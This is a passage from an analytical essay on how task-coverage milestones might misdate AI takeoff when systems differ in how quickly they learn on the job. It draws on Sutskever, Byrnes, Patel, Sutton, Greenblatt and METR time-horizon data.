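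Pooling experience saves time but doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. A fleet of poor learners can master driving quickly because many cars face nearly the same task. It gains much less from pooling when a task is particular to one company, or when the company won't share its data. Some experience also can't be collected in parallel. A thousand copies that start a two-year clinical trial today will still wait two years to learn whether they designed it well.

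The process of developing AI can learn even when none of its products do. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, one of which develops new services. The system that creates a new ability can be different from the one that uses it, so no system has to modify itself. On this view, a company that keeps adding skills to its models is learning, even though each model it releases is fixed.

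But the company's staff may be doing much of that learning. When an engineer writes a program to solve a puzzle, Chollet says, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. The same is partly true when researchers choose a task, collect the data, design the training and correct the model's failures. As AI takes over more of these steps, more of the learning ability belongs to AI. A released model can therefore be a poor learner on its own and still be part of a process that learns quickly. A forecaster who calls AI a poor learner needs to specify whether they mean the model or the process.

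### Is learning just another task?

Drexler's own report contains a strong objection to separating learning from task coverage. "The ability to learn is a capability," he writes. Learning to program and writing a program are both things a computer system can do, though they may seem different in kind when a person does them. If learning is something people do at work, a complete list of tasks already includes it, so task coverage needs no separate measure of learning.

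AI that could do 100% of professionals' tasks would have to learn as well as they do, because professionals regularly master unfamiliar software, new regulations and sometimes whole new fields. A test can show this ability only if the work is new to the AI at the time. If developers knew which field the test would cover, they could train the system on it beforehand, and stored skill would look like learning. Chollet likewise holds that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

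The objection fails when coverage is partial. Suppose learning unfamiliar work makes up 5% of a task list by value. System A can do that 5% and another 15% of the list. System B can do 20% of the list, none of it learning. Both have a snapshot coverage of 20%, so they pass a 20% milestone at the same time. If A then learns to do a further 2% of the list each month, it reaches 44% after a year, while B stays at 20% unless its developers train it further. The coverage total gave learning a weight of 5%, although learning determined how fast A gained the additional 24 percentage points.

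Allowing a year of preparation could reveal this difference. Davidson's one-year clause leaves open whether the system's own learning counts as preparation. If it does, and developers do no further training, coverage with a year's preparation would be 44% for A and 20% for B.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. One of these is long-term memory storage, described as the capability to continually learn new information. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A system could therefore reach 90% without being able to retain anything new. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) questions whether such a system could be called generally intelligent.

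One response is to combine the scores differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ordinary averages with geometric means, which multiply scores together, so that a very low score pulls down the total. GPT-5's scores for four kinds of working memory were 100, 0, 25 and 50. With all four counted equally, their ordinary average is 43.8 and their geometric mean is 1.9, which would be zero without an adjustment for zero scores. With a geometric mean, a system that could store nothing new would get a very low total however good its other abilities were.

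A geometric mean prevents strong scores elsewhere from hiding a total failure to learn, but a zero in any other ability lowers the overall score just as much. GPT-4 also scored zero on hearing, although hearing would hardly help it learn mathematics. Neither a geometric nor an arithmetic mean accounts for how learning can raise the other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they are measuring human-like mental abilities, not predicting automation, so their scores illustrate the problem with adding up abilities without showing how large it is for economic tasks.

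Drexler treats learning as important, since he equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He calls learning a capability to make the point that it need not happen inside the system that does the work. One can accept this and still think that a weighted sum gives learning too little credit. The same problem can arise with other tasks. For example, AI that could do AI research might add many tasks to the total by helping to build better models, even if it retained nothing from one day to the next.

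## A system that learns fast but has few skills

Nobody has yet built a system that starts with few skills but can learn almost any job quickly. Ilya Sutskever and Steven Byrnes both expect that somebody will, but they disagree about how it would enter the economy, and so about what a forecaster counting tasks would see.

### Sutskever's gifted student

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, which had raised $3 billion by November 2025. That month he explained his idea of superintelligence to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*.

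Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. It caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else, so it came to mean AI that can do everything. Pretraining reinforced the idea, because more of it made models better at more or less everything. Sutskever says a human being is not an AGI by this standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by learning as they go.

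Sutskever would like to release a system that is like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first, and would become a programmer or a doctor through trial and error on the job. Patel contrasted this with the OpenAI charter's idea of AI that can already do every job. He asked whether Sutskever meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job, and Sutskever said yes.

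He expects a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. His main evidence that such a system is possible is how well people learn. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which people also learn well. He concludes that people may have a better learning algorithm. He has ideas about what it is but would not discuss them, so outsiders can't judge how close he is. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make them harder to copy.

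His forecast allows for continued progress from current methods. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will instead discover a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff.) The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet the same design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to find.

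One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that a valuable answer can be simple and still take a long time to find. One of his examples is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Confusion about it lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others came up with a simple framework.

Using AI for a new purpose, such as industrial design, now takes development work specific to that purpose. Many researchers expect AI to do this work itself one day, but Byrnes expects the work to become unnecessary. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them who wants to do industrial design can "just figure it out". He thinks copies of a single AI design will do the same. A superintelligence might not know the answer to a question about cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading and experimenting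 it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to become superintelligent. In the scenario *AI-2027*, which assumes that progress continues through language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take two years or less, and possibly almost no time, since a single training run might take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be so low that intelligence would rise rapidly even if the effort going into research stayed the same. He estimates that the new kind of AI will be discovered "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, but stresses that nobody knows.

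Sutskever's system would learn its jobs among other workers, so observers could see its task coverage rise. Byrnes thinks developers will probably still be testing their system when it becomes superintelligent. It would need so little computing power that they would have no urgent need for revenue, and their engineers would gain more from improving it than from selling it. In that case, a forecaster watching the market would see no increase in coverage until too late for the information to be useful.

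### One hundred tasks

Suppose the economy consists of 100 tasks of equal value, and no other AI can do any of them. The fast learner can do 5 on day 0 and masters 10 more each month. Its snapshot coverage, which allows no preparation time, is then

5% + 10% × months since day 0

Coverage reaches 20% after 1.5 months and 100% after 9.5 months. Davidson measures takeoff as the time from 20% to 100% coverage, so takeoff seems to last eight months.

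If the definition allows a year of preparation and counts the system's own learning as preparation, coverage is 100% on day 0, because in a year the system could master 120 tasks, more than the whole list contains. The system therefore passes both milestones on the same day, and the measured length of takeoff is zero.

| Preparation allowed | Coverage on day 0 | 20% reached | 100% reached | Takeoff |
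|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | month 1.5 | month 9.5 | 8 months |
| Three months | 35% | day 0 | month 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| One year | 100% | day 0 | day 0 | none |

The steady rate of ten tasks a month is an assumption. Patel guesses that new employees at SSI become productive on balance after about six months. Suppose the fast learner needs six months for each new task, and its developer runs a separate copy for every task, all starting on day 0. Snapshot coverage stays at 5% for six months and then jumps to 100%, so takeoff is instantaneous even if the forecaster allows the system no time to prepare. Patel describes a similar case in which copies learn every job in the economy at the same time and combine what they learn. The combined system would in effect be superintelligent, even if no AI had ever improved its own design.

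The assumption that no other AI can do the tasks also matters. Suppose language models reach 20% coverage at the start of 2027 and stall at 40%, and the fast learner appears at the start of 2033 and can do all the tasks by mid-October. Measured by snapshot coverage, takeoff lasts almost seven years, although most of the increase came in the last ten months. A year's preparation brings the end of takeoff forward to January 2033, but takeoff still lasts about six years because it began when language models reached 20%.

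### Does "readily" include learning?

Davidson's milestone comes closest of those published to counting the fast learner from day 0, because his "readily" clause allows a year of preparation, which he describes as "work spent engineering and rearranging workflows". Suppose an insurer puts the fast learner in a team of claims handlers, and after a few months it handles claims as well as they do. It is unclear whether the months it spent learning count as that kind of work.

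If the system's own learning counts, the system can readily perform all 100 tasks on day 0. If only the work of engineers and managers counts, it can readily perform 5 on day 0 and reaches 100% nine and a half months later. A shorter version of Davidson's definition requires only that automation "could be done within 1 year", without specifying who or what does the work. That favours counting the system's learning, and so does common sense, since a manager who gives a trainee a place in the team has rearranged the workflow. But Davidson's framework links each level of coverage to the effective compute used in training, and a system that learns on the job acquires most of its skills after training.

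Even on the more generous reading, a forecaster would have to notice that coverage was 100%, and revenue would be a poor guide. Davidson inferred from AI's small market in 2023 that coverage was below 1%, which is reasonable for products businesses have had time to try. But the fast learner earns nothing on day 0, so the same inference would put its coverage near zero.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, would do little better. The system would score 5% on a benchmark that covered all 100 tasks and gave it no time to learn. Byrnes warns that testers will struggle to determine the capabilities of a system that keeps learning, because it may fail to understand something during the test and figure it out later.

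### The case for an earlier date

These examples support an argument that task milestones date the decisive change too late. The argument rests on three assumptions that are open to dispute: that a system can learn very well while it can still do few tasks, that its range of skills then grows quickly, and that the decisive event is the arrival of this ability to learn rather than of the last skill.

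### Would a strong learner start with few skills?

Perhaps nothing can learn quickly unless it already knows a great deal. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that fast learning depends largely on what the learner brings to the task. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people behave. The post cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game to remove cues players normally use, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks. People finished the normal version in under two minutes. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects all at once, players took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. If AI is similar, a strong learner will need a lot of pretraining, and may come out of it with many skills.

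In the comments, Byrnes agreed about the teenager but said this does not explain the whole gap. Nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books for the equivalent of 18 years, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

Whoever is right about the algorithm, a system can have plenty of general knowledge and still have low task coverage. Sutskever's 15-year-old would presumably understand language, objects and people, but could not yet do the work of a doctor or an accountant.

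It is less clear why a company would release a system that learns fast but has few skills. Medical textbooks are easy to add to the training data, and a system trained on them can start bringing in revenue sooner. AI companies are already training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel remarks that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job.

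The first strong learner might also be a modified language model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that researchers have begun trying to let language models learn by changing their weights during use, which no frontier model could do when the paper appeared. If one of these attempts works, the model will start with all the skills it already had. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers more generally how far back a new paradigm would have to branch off from the series of advances that led to modern language models. Those advances include the neural networks of the 1950s and the transformer, the network design language models have used since 2017.

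Even Byrnes's superintelligence "knows a lot about a lot" once it is finished. If the fast learner began with 60 of the 100 tasks, it would master the rest in four months, so a forecaster waiting for 100% snapshot coverage would be four months late instead of nine and a half.

### Would the ability to learn arrive all at once?

The example also assumes that the system learns at full speed from day 0. Byrnes supports this with an analogy to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human.

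The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to have a weaker version of any new kind of AI before they have a complete one, and thinks they might combine it with language models, so that progress partly continues earlier trends. He also expects it to work first on very large computing clusters. Byrnes thinks it may be possible to train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, but Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could do that, someone would have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. As for a simple core, Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of the core of today's language models, which still took many years to develop.

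He draws a different lesson from AlphaZero. He estimates that a tenfold increase in computing power raised it by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from the level of a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to far beyond the best human (about 7.5) would therefore take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects general AI to gain more slowly, at about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

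Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. He argued that takeoff would be gradual only if something held the system back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research while still letting it do impressive things, and he could not think what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that poor computational efficiency could hold it back. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and it would take time to improve the algorithms or obtain more chips.

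Greenblatt has the better case here. He expects a poor version to come first, which fits the history of most technologies, including language models, though that history doesn't rule out a sudden breakthrough. Byrnes offers his very low estimate of the computing power needed as a guess and does not defend it in the post.

If the ability to learn improves gradually, a task milestone can come too early. Suppose the first version of the fast learner starts with 5 tasks and masters only one more a month. After a year, an improved version keeps those skills and masters three a month. After another year, a third version keeps all the earlier skills and masters ten a month, which is full speed. Coverage reaches 20% in month 13, almost a year before the third version arrives, and 100% between four and five months after it arrives. To date the arrival of learning, a forecaster would also have to choose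 a threshold for the ability to learn, just as others choose 20% or 100% for tasks.

### How quickly could its skills spread?

Someone has to employ a system that learns on the job before it can do the work well. Employers accept this from new staff, and they might accept it from software they had seen succeed elsewhere. The system would also need access to their records and someone to correct its mistakes. Sutskever expects strong economic pressure to deploy fast learners widely, and thinks very rapid growth is possible. He also expects countries with friendlier rules to grow faster, and points out that the world is big and much of it "moves at a different speed".

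Sutskever expects AI companies to specialise, because a company that has used a lot of computing power and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, will have a lead that others won't want to chase. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that things would not go that way. Who is right may not matter much for task coverage, because it counts what all AI systems can do together, so ten specialised companies could raise it as quickly as one general one.

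Slow feedback is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks, such as planning which crops a farm should grow, give useful feedback only once a year, and the system needs three years of that feedback. It can do the other 90 tasks after 8.5 months but reaches 100% coverage only after 36 months. Measured by snapshot coverage, takeoff lasts 34.5 months instead of eight. Even with a year of preparation, it lasts two years. Running more copies would not help, because they would all have to wait for the same harvests.

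Byrnes could reply that people also learn from books and from other people's experience, and that a very good learner would need fewer harvests. That would shorten the delay, but books don't contain the answers to some questions, such as whether a new crop will survive a drought. Delays in the physical world also limit what AI can accomplish with skills it already has. One commenter on Byrnes's post asked how far logistics, such as long supply chains, would hold back a superintelligence, and called this the most important question about takeoff speed apart from how much smarter AI can get without more computing power.

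### Which event is decisive?

Even if a strong learner arrives with few skills and acquires the rest within a year, its arrival might not be the event that matters most.

Greenblatt questions whether it matters much that the system learns by itself. AI might instead carry out a research project to train a model for each new task, and he thinks the result would be much the same as long as this was quick and cheap. Byrnes replies with the example of running a restaurant. To train a model for that, an AI research project might collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for practice, neither of which a human owner has to do. Such projects can be slow and expensive, and the data may not exist. Greenblatt accepts that the difference is real but expects it to have little effect on takeoff speed. He adds that people would probably make more use of specially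 built training material if millions could use what one person learned.

They agree that if research projects could add skills as quickly and cheaply as a strong learner could, takeoff would be equally fast either way. Whether projects can do this will vary by task, and restaurant work is probably easier to add than a job for which nobody has kept records. Where they can, the decisive event might be the automation of AI research, which could come before any single system learns the way people do.

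Takeoff can also be dated too early. The original experiments with the transformer used no more than 64 graphics processors, and Patel recalls that it became the standard design only as people tested it with more and more computing power. It would be odd to say that AI transformed programming in 2017 just because the transformer already existed. The fast learner is a stronger case for an early date, because it would acquire its remaining skills largely by itself, whereas the transformer needed years of further work by thousands of people. But the fast learner would still have to learn those skills, and people could still stop it.

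The best date depends on what the forecast is for. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, and on day 0 the fast learner has had no effect. By that definition, even the date of 100% coverage may be too early, since businesses still have to put the system to use. Someone deciding when safeguards must be ready should use day 0, because by the time coverage reaches 20% the system may be a few months from being able to do everything. Byrnes wants the safeguards finished before the new kind of AI looks relevant.

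Fast learning also limits the error in the date, because the faster skills spread, the less time passes between the arrival of learning and full coverage. In the main example the error is nine and a half months, which is very short compared with Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years. It would still matter a great deal to a government that had planned to start preparing at 20% coverage and had counted on having several years after that.

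## A system with many skills that learns poorly

The broad performer can already do most of the work in an economy, but it never improves with use. Today's language models are closer to this than to the fast learner, though they cannot yet do most jobs. Patel and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have argued that such a system would be worth much less than people would expect from its skills.

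### What a job teaches

Patel (2025) explained why he expected transformative AI later than some of his podcast guests did. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show by tidying automatic transcripts, picking clips to post and co-writing essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, self-contained jobs with text as input and output. His main complaint was that they didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, and he had no way to give a model that kind of experience.

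A user can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to the next pupil, who has never played. Models do improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay himself, the model's next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

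Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress, because data on each task is easy enough to collect.

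In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recounts a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that someone would have to train a model for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and then do it again for the laboratory's next small task. He thinks workers do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day.

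In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he now thinks AI will soon automate AI research. But his opinion of how well current models learn hasn't changed. Eleven days later, replying to critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that models still lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build it, but he now thinks that AIs that learn poorly could help to produce ones that learn well.

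### Sutton's big world

Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, has a more general objection to language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast episode, he and his former student Khurram Javed explain what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. A system's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A model whose weights never change can't do this, however much its developer taught it beforehand.

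They think practice in simulators has the same weakness. Their interviewer pointed out that many newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and fix them where they differed from reality, and that nobody can hire such a team for every problem. He wants agents to build their own models of the world and correct them from experience. Sutton says that once an agent has learned a great deal, people could copy it and let the copies go on learning, so that not every agent has to start from nothing.

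Sutton still holds this view in 2026 and has founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the idea. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (Jin, 2026) quotes him as somewhat disappointed by the past eight years, in which the industry concentrated on human data. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026), he said that nobody can build his proposed design yet and AGI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

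The big world hypothesis gives good reason to expect a system that keeps learning to do better than one that stops, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how much better. Much paid work happens in a small and well-documented part of the world, where a fixed approximation might be good enough for years.

### Ninety tasks out of a hundred

Suppose the economy consists of 100 tasks of equal value. The broad performer can do 90 of them on day 0 and learns nothing in use. Each year a random tenth of the tasks disappears, and new tasks that the system can't do take their place. On average the economy loses nine of the system's 90 tasks and one of the other ten, so after a year the system can do 81. Without retraining, its snapshot coverage after n years is

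90% × 0.9^n

and it falls below half during the sixth year.

Now suppose the developer retrains the system at the end of each year, and the retraining adds some share of that year's new tasks.

| Retraining | Day 0 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 81% | 73% | 53% |
| Adds half of the new tasks | 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| Adds nine-tenths of the new tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

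In the long run, coverage approaches the share of new tasks that the system can learn through retraining, regardless of its initial level. If the system can learn only half of them, high initial coverage falls towards 50%.

A forecaster with a 90% threshold would say the system reached the milestone on day 0, while one with a 100% threshold might wait forever. A takeoff measured from 20% to 100% coverage would never end. If the forecaster had fixed the list of tasks on day 0, measured coverage would stay at 90% and would not show the decline.

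Allowing a year of preparation can also hide the decline. If retraining can add nine-tenths of the new tasks within a year, coverage with a year's preparation is always 90%, even on the day before retraining, when the system can do only 81 tasks. The 90% figure assumes that somebody will keep paying for the retraining.

The result depends heavily on how fast work changes, and a tenth a year is only an assumption. If 2% of tasks changed each year, coverage would still be 81% after five years without any retraining. The example also assumes that the system can do none of the new tasks when they appear. Pretraining covers far more than any list of jobs, so a real model would probably manage some new tasks straight away. If it managed half of them, with a tenth of tasks changing each year, coverage would fall only to 86% in the first year.

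### Whether a 90% milestone comes too early

One argument that such a milestone comes too early is that tests usually present one task at a time, which leaves out what a worker learns over months in the same job. This is a fair criticism of many tests, but it applies less to task coverage itself, because "Edit this podcast as well as someone who has edited it for six months" is also a task, and the broad performer would fail it. Patel says that Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, could technically rewrite his transcripts, yet he still paid a person to do it. If the standard is the person he paid, AI had not covered that task. A system that met this standard on 90 tasks out of 100 would be far more capable than one that passed 90 one-off tests.

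The argument also holds only if the economy keeps creating work that the system can't do. The economy certainly creates some, but it is easy to overcount. A claims handler sees different claims every day without the job changing, and a model can often handle that variety from its context. Patel's examples show that local and changing work exists, but not how much of the economy it makes up.

The last premise is that the remaining tasks are the ones that most need learning, and that they limit what the economy can produce. The first part is plausible, since developers have good reason to add the easiest skills first. Patel suggests in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the easiest skills are those a model can practise by repeating the same situation thousands of times. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem on identical copies of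 the software. They can't all try the same checkout page on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them, though developers can build imitation websites for them to use instead. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election, or build an imitation electorate.

The second half of the premise is weaker. The remaining tasks could well limit output, but people would be free to concentrate on them. By Davidson's lower bound, moving everyone to the remaining tenth of tasks would raise output at least tenfold, and even at 81% coverage output would rise more than fivefold. Either increase would be an enormous change by Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The gains would be smaller at first, because people would need months to learn the local knowledge the remaining tasks require, and businesses would need time to reorganise.

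The example of the broad performer is therefore a strong objection to using 90% coverage as the date when AI can replace workers altogether. It is a much weaker objection to using 90% as the date when AI can transform the economy, provided the system does the 90 tasks as well as the people it would replace.

Revenue is a better check on that proviso than on the fast learner's abilities, because a system that is already useful can bring in revenue at once. In December 2025 Patel pointed out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what he would expect if their models were equally capable. Slow adoption might explain part of the gap, though Patel doubts it because companies regularly hire people they hardly know, and he thinks a truly human-like AI would be easier to take on than a new employee.

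### Substitutes for learning on the job

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies instead that an AI company might get most of the benefits of human-like learning without achieving it. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he dismissed most supposed limits of current methods but found two especially plausible: continual learning and data efficiency. He would not have been very surprised if progress on both had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level.

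Kokotajlo nevertheless suggested several substitutes. Pooling experience from all the agents in use might compensate for the large amount of data each skill needs. Very large contexts with file systems, regular weight updates, and quickly building and training on new environments might together compensate for the lack of continual learning. He was explaining how scaled-up versions of current systems could automate AI research, and it remains an open question whether the same substitutes would work for an accountant or a video editor.

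In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, an *AI-2027* co-author described how regular updates might develop. Developers would add another round of training every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. The first version would be clumsy, and better methods would replace it.

Greenblatt commented on the same essay and disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He thinks people on the job mostly notice whether something went well, from a colleague's reaction or the result itself, and adjust. An AI could train on the same signals. Current AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He thought that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and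 that companies just hadn't made this easy for users. He agreed with Patel, however, that AI would not automate white-collar work on a large scale without further progress.

Another possibility is to leave the weights alone and make the context much bigger. As Patel presents the argument, if new employees need about six months to become productive, a model that could hold six months of work in its context might not need to learn in any other way. His main objection is that this uses far too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word) in its context. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens, which at that rate would need 320 gigabytes. People keep a few general lessons from their work rather than a detailed record, and Patel thinks this compression is part of what makes those lessons useful in new situations.

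He also describes on-policy self-distillation, a way to move such lessons into the weights. By the end of a long session, a model has all the mistakes and corrections in its context. The developer trains the original model, which has seen none of them, to make the same predictions as the experienced one. This needs no program to check the results, but the experienced model must have learned the right things during the session. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then, if the user approves of the results, pass on what it learned to the shared model. In June 2025 he had seen no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, so he has moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view.

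The same reasoning applies to a whole system, such as Drexler's collection of services, which could keep up with a changing economy even if none of the services that did the work learned from it.

### When the substitutes are enough

A delay in retraining doesn't necessarily put a model at a disadvantage to people, who also need time to learn new work. Its effect depends on how long the delay is relative to how long the task lasts. If a tenth of tasks change each year, spread evenly over the year, about 10% of tasks are always less than a year old and 2.6% are less than three months old. A developer who could add every task, but took a year to do it, would keep snapshot coverage at about 90%. With a three-month delay, coverage would be about 97%. But if a task changes completely every month, a model retrained every three months will always have outdated training for that task and will have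 to rely on its context and files.

Cost is a bigger problem for small, local tasks. Suppose it costs $50,000 to train a model to recognise cells on one laboratory's slides, and the model saves the laboratory $4,000 a year. The project would take more than twelve years to pay for itself. If 100 laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, they could share the model and recover the cost in about six weeks. A single laboratory could recover its cost just as quickly if AI could do the whole project for $500.

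Adding skills is still expensive. Patel (2026) says in *The sample efficiency black hole* that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Data companies even hire specialists to demonstrate how to convert old documents into polished Word files. Kokotajlo suggests that AI could build training environments quickly, which would lower this cost most where a computer can check the answers.

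Even a well-funded developer can lack data. The programming tool Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit using a model that does learn from use, but it learns only which suggestions people accept, and it draws on more than 400 million requests a day. Javed objects that a user who wants to teach a model something specific shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 others over what the shared model learns. Cursor collects large batches because training a whole model on a single example causes catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes this problem is "totally curable" if each weight learns at its own rate, so that most weights barely change. Javed expects that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use this method.

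Pooling experience also brings diminishing returns. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less. Even a fairly small number of AI consultants might therefore learn most of what consulting jobs have in common, but not how a particular client makes decisions.

These conditions suggest different answers for different kinds of work:

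| Work | Who shares it | Main difficulty | Most promising substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a new tax form | millions of people | a short delay | retraining |
| Applying one insurer's claims rules | one company | private data | context and files |
| Identifying cells on one laboratory's slides | one laboratory | cost per task | training, if AI makes it cheap |
| Running an election campaign | few people | rare results that nobody can replay | none is clearly enough |

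If most work is like the first two rows, lack of human-like learning would delay the broad performer by months at most, and 90% coverage would be a reasonable date for the decisive change. The more work there is like the last row, the longer full automation would lag behind 90% coverage.

How much too early a task-coverage definition dates takeoff depends on when better learners arrive. Introducing the podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the AI researcher debating him, gives around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If a system with many skills reached 90% coverage in 2028 and full automation arrived on Erdil's median date, people would still be doing some of the work for twelve years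 after the milestone.

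## What tests show about skill and learning in current systems

In results from 2026, the best models still fail most tests built from complete paid jobs, while one of them has outscored ordinary people on a test designed to measure learning. Models just like the broad performer would instead do well on tests of skill and badly on tests of learning.

### Time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR works out how their success rate falls as the human time rises. Its original method assumes a curve of this form:

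chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 27 hours. If b is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. If b is 0.5, it reaches that rate only on tasks of up to about 1.7 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how far an employer could trust them.

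The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold rise each year. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

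The trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR then had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

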